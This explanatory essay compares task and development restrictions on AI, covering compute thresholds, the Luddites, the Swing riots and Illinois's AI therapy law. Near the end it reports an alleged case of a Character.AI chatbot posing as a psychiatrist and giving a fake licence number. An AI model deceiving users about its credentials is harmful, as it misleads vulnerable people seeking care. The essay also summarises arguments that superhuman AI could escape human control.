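# Limiting what machines may do and whether general AI may be built

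## Two kinds of restriction: on tasks and on development

Laws, contracts and treaties can limit machines in two ways. A task restriction forbids or limits the use of machines for a given kind of work, regardless of what machines exist. A development restriction forbids, caps or delays the building of a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system, regardless of how anyone might later use it. Task restrictions are much older. The English textile workers known as Luddites were already fighting over employers' use of machinery in 1811. Development restrictions on AI are recent and respond to efforts by several large companies to build general AI (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks is called superintelligence.

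The Illinois General Assembly passed a task restriction in 2025, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Therapists may still use AI to manage appointments or keep client records, but may not let it converse with clients as a therapist would or decide on treatment by itself. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. This is a human-in-the-loop requirement, a rule that a person must make or review a decision a machine helps with.

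*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress, is an example of a development restriction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed it in September 2026 to prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. The prohibition depends on what a system can do, so it would cover a superintelligent system for cancer research as well as one for waging war.

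The difference in timing greatly affects enforcement. Therapy happens between identifiable people, with a client who can complain, a licence that the state can check and usually a bill. The Illinois licensing department can investigate, hold a hearing and impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. An AI developer trains a new system before it has any customers, and an inspector visiting the data center would see only racks of processors. Even the developer may not know what the finished system will be able to do. A development restriction therefore needs a proxy for ability that can be measured in advance, usually the amount of computation used in training.

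A development restriction can prevent harms that no rule on use would, such as damage by a system still in the laboratory. A task restriction lets the technology keep improving, so the temptation to break or repeal the rule is likely to grow. Still, there is a case for restricting use first. A Brookings commentary, *We should all be Luddites* (2025), argues that rules on development do not address the central question of who decides where AI is used and who gains from it. It calls for clear rules on where AI may replace human decision-makers.

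### Bans, moratoria, caps, permits and taxes

Restrictions of both kinds come in several forms, which people often confuse in public debate. A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. A moratorium forbids it until a particular date or event. A cap allows it only up to a stated quantity. A permit scheme makes it illegal unless an authority approves the particular case. A tax makes it more expensive but leaves it legal for anyone willing to pay.

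One law can combine a ban, a moratorium and a permit scheme. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Sanders and Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has set safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys them. Someone could reasonably support one part of the bill and oppose another.

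A moratorium's strength depends on what ends it. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to halt construction of new data centers until legislation is in place that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Such a moratorium would last until legislators agree, which could take months or decades. It would also restrict AI development only indirectly, by limiting the buildings that AI companies need rather than the AI systems themselves.

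Proposals often combine caps with permits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements (a GPU is the type of processor mostly used to train AI). It separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Under three of the eight proposals it covers, a developer would need permission above one threshold and could not get it above a higher one.

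### Why people want restrictions

Three motives for restriction recur. One is to protect livelihoods from displacement, the loss of work by people whose tasks a machine takes over. Another is to keep human judgement in decisions where a mistake would be grave or someone has to be answerable, as in medicine or policing. The third is to avoid losing control over machines altogether. *Close the Gates*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), argues that systems that outperform human experts at most things could do AI research and so build more capable successors, which would then do the same. Aguirre expects this process, called recursive self-improvement, to end in intelligences that people cannot control. He concludes that nobody should build such systems now, or perhaps ever, and concedes that few AI researchers hold this position.

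A single rule can serve more than one motive. The only aim in the Illinois act's purpose clause is to protect people who seek therapy. A statement of the law's aims in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) adds a second, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Both aims support the law as long as AI therapy is bad. If trials showed that it was safe and worked well, the argument from patient protection would weaken, while the argument from jobs would, if anything, get stronger.

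Which form of restriction makes sense also depends on the motive. Someone worried about livelihoods may be content with a tax, because slower automation gives workers time to adjust and the revenue can support those who lose their jobs. A tax is of little use to someone worried about loss of control, because on that view a single sufficiently capable system could cause disaster even if its owner had paid the tax. People with this worry therefore tend to prefer bans and caps.

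### Narrow and general systems

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as playing Go, recognizing faces or transcribing speech, and some narrow systems outperform every human at their task. A general-purpose system does many kinds. Aguirre points out that breadth and skill are separate, since GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, was general but did not outperform experts at their own work. General AI in the sense of AGI needs both breadth and skill.

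General-purpose models get their breadth from the way they are trained. To build a narrow system, developers choose a task, collect examples with the right answers attached, and train the system to reproduce those answers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training of general-purpose models differs. The developers of a language model hide words in a huge amount of text and train the model to fill in the blanks. Nobody has to supply the answers, since the text already contains them. To predict missing words in any sentence, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks that nobody trained it to do.

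This has proved difficult to put into law. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is close to circular. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; republished by PPC Land, 2025) state that a precise list of the necessary abilities is not feasible. Their rule of thumb is that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is still narrow, even if its training took ten times that much. Elsewhere, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a definition in only five of twenty binding instruments. Most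 of those definitions describe what a model produces, such as text or images, and few capture generality.

General systems are hard to restrict by task partly because they have so many uses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument using the case of British policing. A narrow tool needs labelled data, specialist engineers and substantial funding. That expense limited how many tools reached the police, and each did one definable thing, so regulators and auditors had a fair chance of keeping up. With a general model, each new application requires only a prompt. The model that drafts an officer's emails can also summarize a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk, and it can do comparable work in a hospital or a law firm. A legislature that regulates one occupation at a time therefore has to write many rules for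 one product.

Relins and Birks also doubt that human review will be an effective safeguard. An officer given a score by a narrow tool still has to do the thinking, whereas a general model produces a finished analysis in persuasive prose, which leaves the reviewer less independent basis for disagreeing. Their preprint argues from the properties of the technology and from earlier research, so it gives reasons to expect review to fail but doesn't measure how often it does. They also recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until adequate evidence exists. This moratorium would be an unusual hybrid, because it restricts only one field of work but defines the forbidden tools by their generality.

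Wang and colleagues start from the same facts but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, recommending that lawmakers regulate the uses and effects of a model rather than the model itself. One model can screen job applicants, assess loans, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The dangers have little in common: discrimination in hiring, invented citations in a legal brief, security holes in code. A rule that covers all these uses has to ignore the details that make each one dangerous and rely on technical properties such as size and computation. This argument is strong if the harm arises in use. It is much weaker against someone like Aguirre, for whom the danger is that the system exists and can act, whatever its owner intended. Much of the disagreement between supporters of task restrictions and supporters of development restrictions is over where the danger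 arises.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as one multiplication. (FLOP per second measures how fast a computer works, and the two are confused even in specialist papers.) A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

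For many large language models a simple approximation is good enough:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. The formula has a factor of six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes roughly four more. The formula holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

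Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations. The Commission's guidelines, in PPC Land's copy, also explain how to calculate such a figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed in use. With the values they assume for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second, half of it in use), 10,000 chips would need about three weeks to train this model. Supporters of development restrictions consider such calculations important, since 10,000 specialized chips are easier to find than a piece of software.

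The example falls just short of 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and its developer takes on extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines accept estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25. Four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would make training illegal above a set figure, which is 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The example model would exceed the lowest of these caps and comply with the other three.

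Compute is a rough guide to ability. It does not closely track the size of a model: among the Commission's examples, one with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developers used about eleven times as much text. A more serious problem for any cap is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. As methods improve, a fixed cap will gradually permit what it was meant to prevent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and better model designs have a similar effect, and suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. That is sensible for a permit scheme, but a cap relies more heavily on the compute figure because nobody examines the model before the rule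 forbids it.

### Four questions for any restriction

Rules differ in what they restrict, who can enforce them, and who bears the burden. A law's title can mislead about its scope. A law against "AI therapy" that allows AI note-taking, for example, is narrower than it sounds. A state licensing office can police its own licensees, but it has no power over a training run in another country. The burden of a rule may fall on the company, its customers, or people who would have benefited from a machine that nobody was allowed to build or use.

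Restrictions on tasks can undo what already exists more easily than restrictions on development can. Illinois can order a company to stop offering AI therapy, and the service ends. A model is harder to withdraw because anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers learned in training, can run it. The Sanders and Casar bill would have a federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That is feasible if the only copy is in one company's data center. If the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its weights for anyone to download, the agency would first have to find every copy.

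## The Luddites and the laws they wanted enforced

Between 1811 and 1813 English textile workers in three regions tried to get rid of machines that their employers had already installed. They signed their threats "Ned Ludd", after a legendary apprentice who attacked his knitting frame with a hammer when he was reprimanded for loose work. The historian Adrian Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, thinks the modern use of "Luddite" for anyone who blindly dislikes technology seriously misstates their attitude. They objected to particular machines and particular uses of machines, and many believed that the law supported them or should do so.

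The disturbances came during a slump. Britain's economic war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, so the cotton and woollen trades lost a large market. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised food prices as work grew scarcer.

### What each trade opposed

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire made stockings on hand-worked frames, mostly in villages around the city. Most rented their frames by the week, paying even when they had no work, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. They objected mainly to cheap goods made on an old machine, the wide frame. Knitters had long used it to make pantaloons without dispute. A proper stocking came off a frame as a tube, but the wide frame produced a flat sheet that could be cut up and sewn into stockings. Women and apprentices could make these "cut-ups" with little training, and the knitters thought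 them shoddy goods that would ruin the trade's reputation and wages. They demanded an end to cut-ups and a return to the prices that 139 hosiers had agreed to in 1805. The *Nottingham Review*, a newspaper, explained that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods made on them.

In Yorkshire, the croppers objected to the machines themselves. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its nap, the fuzzy surface, and cutting it level with hand shears that weighed about 40 pounds. The work was skilled and well paid. The gig mill mechanized the raising of the nap and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting, which left croppers with almost nothing to do. No agreement on wages could have settled the matter, so they wanted the machines taken down.

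The handloom weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire opposed the steam-powered loom. Inventors had been working on it since the 1780s, but it could not weave even coarse calico at a profit until about 1811. It had therefore barely begun to compete with the weavers, whose piece rates were already falling for other reasons. The weavers tried to negotiate limits on its use with manufacturers but failed.

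All three trades wanted restrictions on the tasks machines could be used for. None of them asked Parliament to ban invention, and the knitters would have been content for people to keep using the wide frame to make pantaloons.

### Old statutes and a new bill

The croppers had a law against gig mills, one of the two machines they opposed. The journal of the House of Lords lists "An Act for the putting down of Gigg-Mills" among those passed in 1552, under Edward VI. A 1563 statute required seven years' apprenticeship in many trades, which limited how fast employers could bring in new workers. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* traces the later disturbances partly to the standing that such laws gave skilled labour.

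By 1800 employers were ignoring both statutes, and enforcing them would have been awkward. *The Industrial Revolution*, by the economic historian William Cunningham, reports that riots broke out when gig mills arrived in Wiltshire around 1802, although similar machines had been running in Gloucestershire for some time. Nobody was sure whether the new gig mill was the device Parliament had banned 250 years earlier.

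The apprenticeship rule was even further from actual practice. A person could learn to weave in two or three years, so many of the best workmen had never served seven. A Halifax manufacturer told a parliamentary committee in 1803 that not one woollen worker in ten had served a regular apprenticeship. He also expected nine tenths of the existing workforce to lose their jobs if the courts applied the statute. These were an employer's estimates and probably favoured his own side. But the weavers' side had not kept to the law either, since the trustees of the Leeds cloth halls had let a five-year term become customary in place of the legal seven.

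Parliament suspended the woollen laws in 1803 and kept renewing the suspension while it considered what to do. In its 1806 *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture*, a committee treated the gig-mill ban as a rule about quality. Once its members were satisfied that machines finished cloth as well as hands did, they saw no reason to enforce the ban. The croppers' real concern was employment, which the committee did not consider a sufficient reason. The Illinois therapy law may have the same weakness, because its purpose clause is about protecting clients.

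No Tudor statute mentioned the shearing frame, because it was a new invention, and the committee regarded it as outside its enquiry. The croppers had spent years defending a ban on the other machine, which posed less of a threat to them. Parliament repealed the woollen statutes in 1809 and abolished compulsory apprenticeship in other trades a few years later.

Employers had a serious argument for repeal. In 1791 the Cloth Merchants of Leeds pointed out, in *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants*, that finishers elsewhere in Yorkshire and in five other counties had installed or ordered the new machines. They feared that Leeds would lose its staple trade to those places if it didn't use the machines too. A national ban would have prevented other counties from gaining this advantage, but it would not have stopped foreign competitors, such as France, from doing so.

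The weavers fared no better. They had petitioned and gone on strike in 1808, but Parliament rejected one minimum-wage proposal after another, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history of the period.

The framework knitters came to Parliament last, in the spring of 1812, after a winter of breaking frames. Until then they had relied on a charter that Charles II had granted to their company. They read it as allowing only full-made stockings and authorizing the destruction of frames that produced "spurious articles". A declaration issued from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" in January 1812 cited this power, so at least some of the frame-breakers saw themselves as enforcing the law. The company then collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill against "frauds and abuses" in the trade. Its leader, Gravener Henson, thought that their only opponents were "Dr Smith's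 Disciples", the followers of the economist Adam Smith. There were enough of them to defeat the bill, which lost most of its content on its way through Parliament before the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before them again.

### From Arnold to the York gallows

Frame-breaking began as a way to put pressure on hosiers. Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, broke into workshops and removed a part called the jack-wire from frames that were making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without doing lasting damage. The hosiers would not give way. On 11 March knitters from the villages demonstrated in Nottingham, and that night a crowd in Arnold destroyed about 50 frames.

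It worked for a while. Fifteen days later the city's hosiers publicly recommended that the whole trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer. It failed in the autumn because nothing bound the hosiers who had not joined it, and every hosier who underpaid made it harder for the others to keep paying. The attacks then spread to Derbyshire and Leicestershire but remained mostly selective. In November a party lost a man to gunfire at a hosier's house in Bulwell. It destroyed the hosier's furniture but still smashed only the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. By the end of January 1812 the knitters were breaking nearly 100 frames a week.

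The government responded with the Frame-Breaking Act of March 1812, which made frame-breaking punishable by death. An act of 1788 already allowed up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, but nobody had yet used it successfully. Lord Byron opposed the new measure in the Lords. The town clerk of Nottingham, who opposed the Luddites, also warned against it because his informants had told him they would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. He was right about the effect on prosecutions. At the spring assizes, the periodic criminal court, judges had to apply the 1788 act because the offences predated the new one, and they sentenced five men to transportation. The threat of hanging and the arrival of more soldiers nevertheless brought an uneasy quiet to the region.

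The Yorkshire attacks started on 22 February 1812, near Huddersfield. Armed men with blackened faces surrounded a workshop, broke the shearing frames, called a roll by number and marched off. Small workshops were impossible to defend. By early April most of the small masters who had bought frames had dismantled them or lost them. Many had bought them reluctantly, because they could not otherwise match the large mills' prices.

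A few large mill owners kept their frames running, which put every small master without one at a disadvantage and undid much of what the croppers had achieved. In April a large party attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, which was fortified inside and guarded by soldiers, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. The Luddites then turned to raiding for arms and perhaps, in some places, to plotting against the state.

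In Lancashire, the attacks on looms merged with food riots and took place in daylight. After crowds besieged Daniel Burton's mill at Middleton for two days and destroyed his house, the firm announced that it would stop using its power looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover its losses. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held some 170 steam looms, causing more than £6,000 of damage. Although the attacks had stopped production at two mills, no manufacturer had agreed to limit the use of the power loom. The dead at Middleton included miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, so the weavers had support well beyond their own trade.

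By May 1812 General Maitland commanded about 7,000 soldiers around Manchester, and two other generals had about 6,000 between them in the Midlands and Yorkshire. Historians often remark that this was more than Wellington first took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal. Randall cites an estimate of about 35,000 with local militia included. Maitland also ran spies, and magistrates detained and probably tortured suspects. In January 1813 about 60 men stood trial before a special court at York. According to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, 17 of them were hanged, three for the murder of Horsfall. The Frame-Breaking Act covered only the knitting trade, so these men were sentenced under other laws.

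### What happened to the machines

Croppers later gave their own count of the machines in a petition from Leeds and the surrounding district, which Hansard printed in its report of a Commons debate in February 1817. By their count, Yorkshire had five gig mills and no more than 100 pairs of shears worked by machinery in 1806, and 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs by 1817. Both had multiplied about fourteenfold in eleven years, despite the most violent campaign against machinery the country had seen.

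The petitioners also reported how many croppers had work:

| Date | No work | Some work | Full work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 | 1,380 | 922 |
| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 | 1,352 | 860 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 | 1,445 | 763 |

At the last count, fewer than a quarter of the croppers had full employment and over a third had none. Those with some work averaged between five and ten shillings a week. Machinery cannot account for all of the reported hardship, because the petitioners had good reason to emphasise it and trade was depressed after the war ended in 1815. But the decline did not reverse, and Spartacus Educational notes that few croppers could find work in the woollen industry by the 1820s.

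It is harder to tell whether the Luddites delayed the machines, though they plainly did in the small workshops in 1812, where owners did not put their frames back while the danger lasted. Nobody seems to have counted machines between 1806 and 1817, so the delay could have been one year or several. The petitioners dated the rapid increase from about 1809, when Parliament repealed the old statutes. That would suggest that even a poorly enforced law had held employers back, perhaps because investors were reluctant to put money into machines that a court might declare illegal. Fear of violence also held employers back, and the two causes are hard to separate.

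Most of what politicians have since offered displaced workers was already present in the debate of 1817. The petitioners asked Parliament to restrain the machines or find some other remedy. They argued that machine finishing was neither better nor cheaper, but many employers paid for it, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Lord Lascelles, who presented the petition, had told them not to expect much, given the state of the woollen industry in other countries. Henry Brougham, a reforming member, called any check on machinery "as impolitic as it would be impracticable". He also conceded that workers displaced from one trade could no longer find work in another, and called this a serious evil. He suggested letting them emigrate, which the law forbade skilled workers to do. The Commons ordered the petition to lie on the table, which meant it took no action.

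### The Swing riots

In 1830 farm labourers in southern and eastern England rose against the threshing machine. Threshing, the beating of grain out of its husks, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The rising began in Kent in August, and labourers burned barns and hayricks, broke machines and sent letters signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the movement down and the courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

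In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They counted machines mentioned in advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830, usually for the sale of a farm that had one, and added those recorded in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of those without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one. After adjustment for population density, the share of farm workers and other differences, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents, compared with an average of 0.31 per parish.

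This correlation could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if some unrecorded feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. The economists therefore used soil type as an instrument, a factor that affects how many machines a parish had but should not otherwise affect rioting. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and soil type affects where farmers grow it. Parishes with more heavy clay soil had fewer machines and fewer riots. Using this method, the economists estimated that each machine led to more than six extra incidents.

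That figure is suspiciously large, at more than sixteen times the simple estimate. Thin records probably explain part of the gap. They contain about 600 machines for the whole country over three decades, barely more than rioters attacked in six months, so each recorded machine may stand for several others. The method also fails if soil influenced rioting in some other way, such as through the kind of winter work that farms offered. The finding that machines caused unrest looks solid, but the estimated size of the effect looks unreliable.

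Labourers displaced by machines rioted most where they had few other ways to make a living. They rioted less in parishes near manufacturing towns, where they could leave for other work, and machines provoked more unrest where enclosure had taken away common land.

Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard account in 1969, thought the riots delayed the machines and judged Swing the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. An early version of the economists' study, Caprettini and Voth (2017), reported that adoption of new technology and patenting both slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. Their September 2019 working paper repeated the claim, but the abstract of the published article leaves it out. This may not be a retraction, since the journal prints only short papers, but it does make the evidence for a lasting delay weaker than the evidence that machines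 caused the riots.

If Swing did succeed where the Luddites failed, a likely reason is that threshing machines mattered less to their owners' profits than shearing frames did. A mill owner without shearing frames lost business to rivals who had them, while a farmer who went back to threshing by hand lost little, because the work could be spread over the winter, labour was cheap, and local ratepayers had to support the unemployed anyway. On this view, people can hold back a machine most easily when its owner has little to gain from it, and a very profitable machine would be harder to hold back.

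### Bargaining, rebellion and wages

Historians disagree about what the Luddites were doing. Hobsbawm's 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers* described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal and strikes were hard to sustain among scattered workers, so destroying an employer's property was a practical way to pressure him. This account fits Nottinghamshire well, where the knitters named their price, spared hosiers who paid it and won concessions more than once. It fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers would not accept a shearing frame at any price.

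Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, wanted to rescue "the Luddite cropper" and others like him from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He allowed that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but denied that later events are the right standard for judging them, since they had to live through the change and later generations did not. He also saw Luddism as close to revolution, a response to the state ending its protection of customary trades and imposing free markets on people who did not want them. Other historians find little evidence of revolutionary aims, at least in the Midlands. Randall thinks industrial protest and radical politics mixed in different proportions in each region, and his evidence supports this. The knitters, who still had some hope that Parliament would help them, stayed away from insurrection longest.

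*Engels' Pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, compares output with wages in Britain, which bears on whether the Luddites had a point. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only about 12 per cent. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital. The pattern reversed between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by about 90 per cent and real wages by about 123 per cent.

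These numbers depend on difficult estimates of what working families paid for food and rent. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, but in 1998 Charles Feinstein estimated a much smaller rise. Allen relies on Feinstein's series. Even if average wages rose more than Feinstein estimated, croppers and handloom weavers, whose trades were under attack, could still have been ruined.

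Economists usually reply that the Luddites' descendants became far richer than any cropper had ever been, mainly because of machinery. If Parliament had enforced the Tudor statutes in every trade, that growth might not have happened. Allen's own explanation partly supports this reply. He argues that high profits during the pause paid for the investment that later raised wages, so if workers had succeeded in defending their wages in 1812, they might have delayed those gains.

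Even if all of this is true, the Luddites may have been right about their own interests. A cropper who was 25 in 1812 was 53 by 1840, when average wages began to climb quickly. He bore the losses, while his grandchildren and the buyers of cheap cloth benefited. Parliament had no economic need to leave him with so little. It could have taxed the machines or pensioned off the croppers, but in 1817 they were offered only sympathy and perhaps passage abroad. Modern models of the best tax on automation start from this mismatch between who loses and who gains.

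### How far the precedent reaches

Both sides of the argument about AI now invoke the Luddites. In the commentary discussed earlier, Brookings describes them as skilled workers who did not hate technology but resisted its use to concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, and takes this as a model for public control over where AI is deployed. This account is fair for Nottinghamshire but too kind to the movement as a whole, since the croppers and weavers wanted certain machines gone whoever controlled them. The history is also less encouraging for rules on deployment than the commentary implies. The ban on gig mills was such a rule, and it lasted only until the people who profited from the machine had more influence in Parliament than the people it displaced.

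The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) draws the opposite lesson in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He regards fear of unemployment from AI as the latest in a series of panics going back to the mechanical loom, and argues that every major technology has eventually produced more jobs at higher wages. The British record supports his claim over a century or more, but not over the working life of a handloom weaver, and policy-makers have to care about both periods.

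The more important disagreement is whether the long-run recovery would happen again. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, argue that automation raises wages only under certain conditions. It has to create new tasks for people or more hiring in related work, and workers need enough bargaining power to claim a share. Nineteenth-century machines met the first condition because each did only one thing. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts, drive a train or teach a child, so people moved into work that machines could not do. General AI, by definition, could do most of the new intellectual tasks as well. Andreessen's answer is that if machines did all existing work, prices would collapse and people would spend the savings on new things, which would create new jobs. That holds only if people can still do something more cheaply or more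 acceptably than the machines. They may well be able to, for instance in care or in anything where customers want a human being. But the Luddite precedent cannot settle this, because the machines of 1812 left most other work to people.

If AI displaces one occupation, its members can move to another, as labourers near towns such as Manchester could in the Swing study. If it displaces many office occupations at once, the nearest alternatives disappear too, and the reaction could be closer to that of an isolated wheat parish. But displaced workers today have votes, legal unions and unemployment benefits, which the croppers lacked, so they have better means of getting compensation and less reason to riot.

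The argument from competition is almost the same today. The merchants of Leeds feared competition from Gloucestershire, Lascelles feared it from foreign manufacturers, and governments now fear that restrictions at home will give foreign rivals an advantage. Each time, those making the argument also stood to profit from the machines, or answered to people who did. That is a reason to examine their claims closely, but it does not make the claims false.

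The Luddites are a poor precedent for restrictions on AI development, because nobody in 1812 thought a shearing frame might escape its owner's control or design a better shearing frame. Aguirre's case against building systems that outperform human experts depends on such systems being hard to control, not on their taking jobs, so it would stand even if every displaced worker received a generous pension for life. Calling him a Luddite therefore misrepresents his argument, and the fact that the handloom weavers' grandchildren were better off does not refute it.

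## Laws that reserve a task for people: therapy in Illinois and dismissal in California

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The same year the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a similar program could treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists.

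The suggestion appalled Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. He thought people understand each other because they have bodies, were once children and expect to die, and that a machine without that history would remain alien to them however much it knew. He also separated deciding, which can be a calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and for which someone is responsible. He therefore objected to computers acting as judges or psychiatrists. His strongest claim was that substituting a machine for a person is wrong in relationships that depend on respect, understanding and love, however good the results.

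The main reply to Weizenbaum came from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He had asked in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. In a 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*, he wrote that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was capable of it. On this view, a task should stay with people only as long as they do it better. No trial result could refute Weizenbaum's strongest claim, but it is difficult to impose on a patient who prefers the machine or has no therapist.

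The Illinois therapy act combines the two positions rather awkwardly. Its stated purpose is to protect clients, which is McCarthy's kind of reason. But the act requires a licence that only a human can hold, and it makes no exception for a chatbot that does well in trials.

### What the Illinois act covers

Both chambers passed the act unanimously in 2025, according to the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces it (IDFPR, 2025). Representative Barbara Hernandez, who championed the act, compared an AI therapist to someone with no medical training diagnosing a patient's stomach pain. She called such services a "disingenuous and dangerous workaround" (Illinois House Democrats, 2025).

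The Illinois General Assembly allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy, including through internet services. It also barred those professionals from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. Unlike the rule on treatment plans, this ban has no exception for output that the therapist reviews, so a therapist could not use software that flags signs of distress in a client's voice, even if she checked every flag.

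Therapists may use AI for scheduling, record-keeping, billing, finding referrals and looking for trends in anonymized client data. They remain fully responsible for what it produces. If they want AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, they must tell the client in writing what the tool is for and get specific consent; clicking "accept" on general terms of use does not count.

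The department scales each fine to the harm done, up to $10,000 per violation, but the act does not define what counts as one violation. The operator of a popular chatbot could owe an enormous amount if each conversation counts separately, but no more than $10,000 if the whole service counts as one violation, which would matter little to a large company.

The clearest effect reported so far is that the company behind the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules. This comes from Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, an aggregator's summary, which also says that the department investigates complaints from the public. The summary names no company that has paid a fine.

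### Chatbots that do not call themselves therapists

It is less clear whether the act covers a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, when someone uses it for emotional support. The act defines therapy broadly, as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". But the chatbot's company can argue that it offers help with any subject and that the user chose to talk about a divorce. The act also exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. It lists reassurance and empathy as forms of "therapeutic communication", but that term applies only in clinical or professional settings, and the rule that uses it binds only licensed professionals.

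The act is therefore hardest on products that openly call themselves therapy. An Illinois resident who loses access to Ash can still take the same problem to a general chatbot not marketed as therapy, which may have been built with less thought for people in crisis.

States can also use older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act, which is decades old and does not mention AI. The company's Character.AI platform lets users create and talk to fictional characters. The complaint, as described in National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), alleges that a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, a character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. When he told it he felt sad and empty, it offered to book an assessment, claimed that as a doctor it could assess him for medication, and gave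 him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* reports that, according to the complaint, the character had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

This route covers any company whose chatbot claims a licence, whatever its main purpose. But if the case depends on the false claim to be a doctor, a company could comply by stopping its chatbots from making that claim while still letting them discuss depression with anyone who asks.

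### Trials, harms and the shortage of therapists

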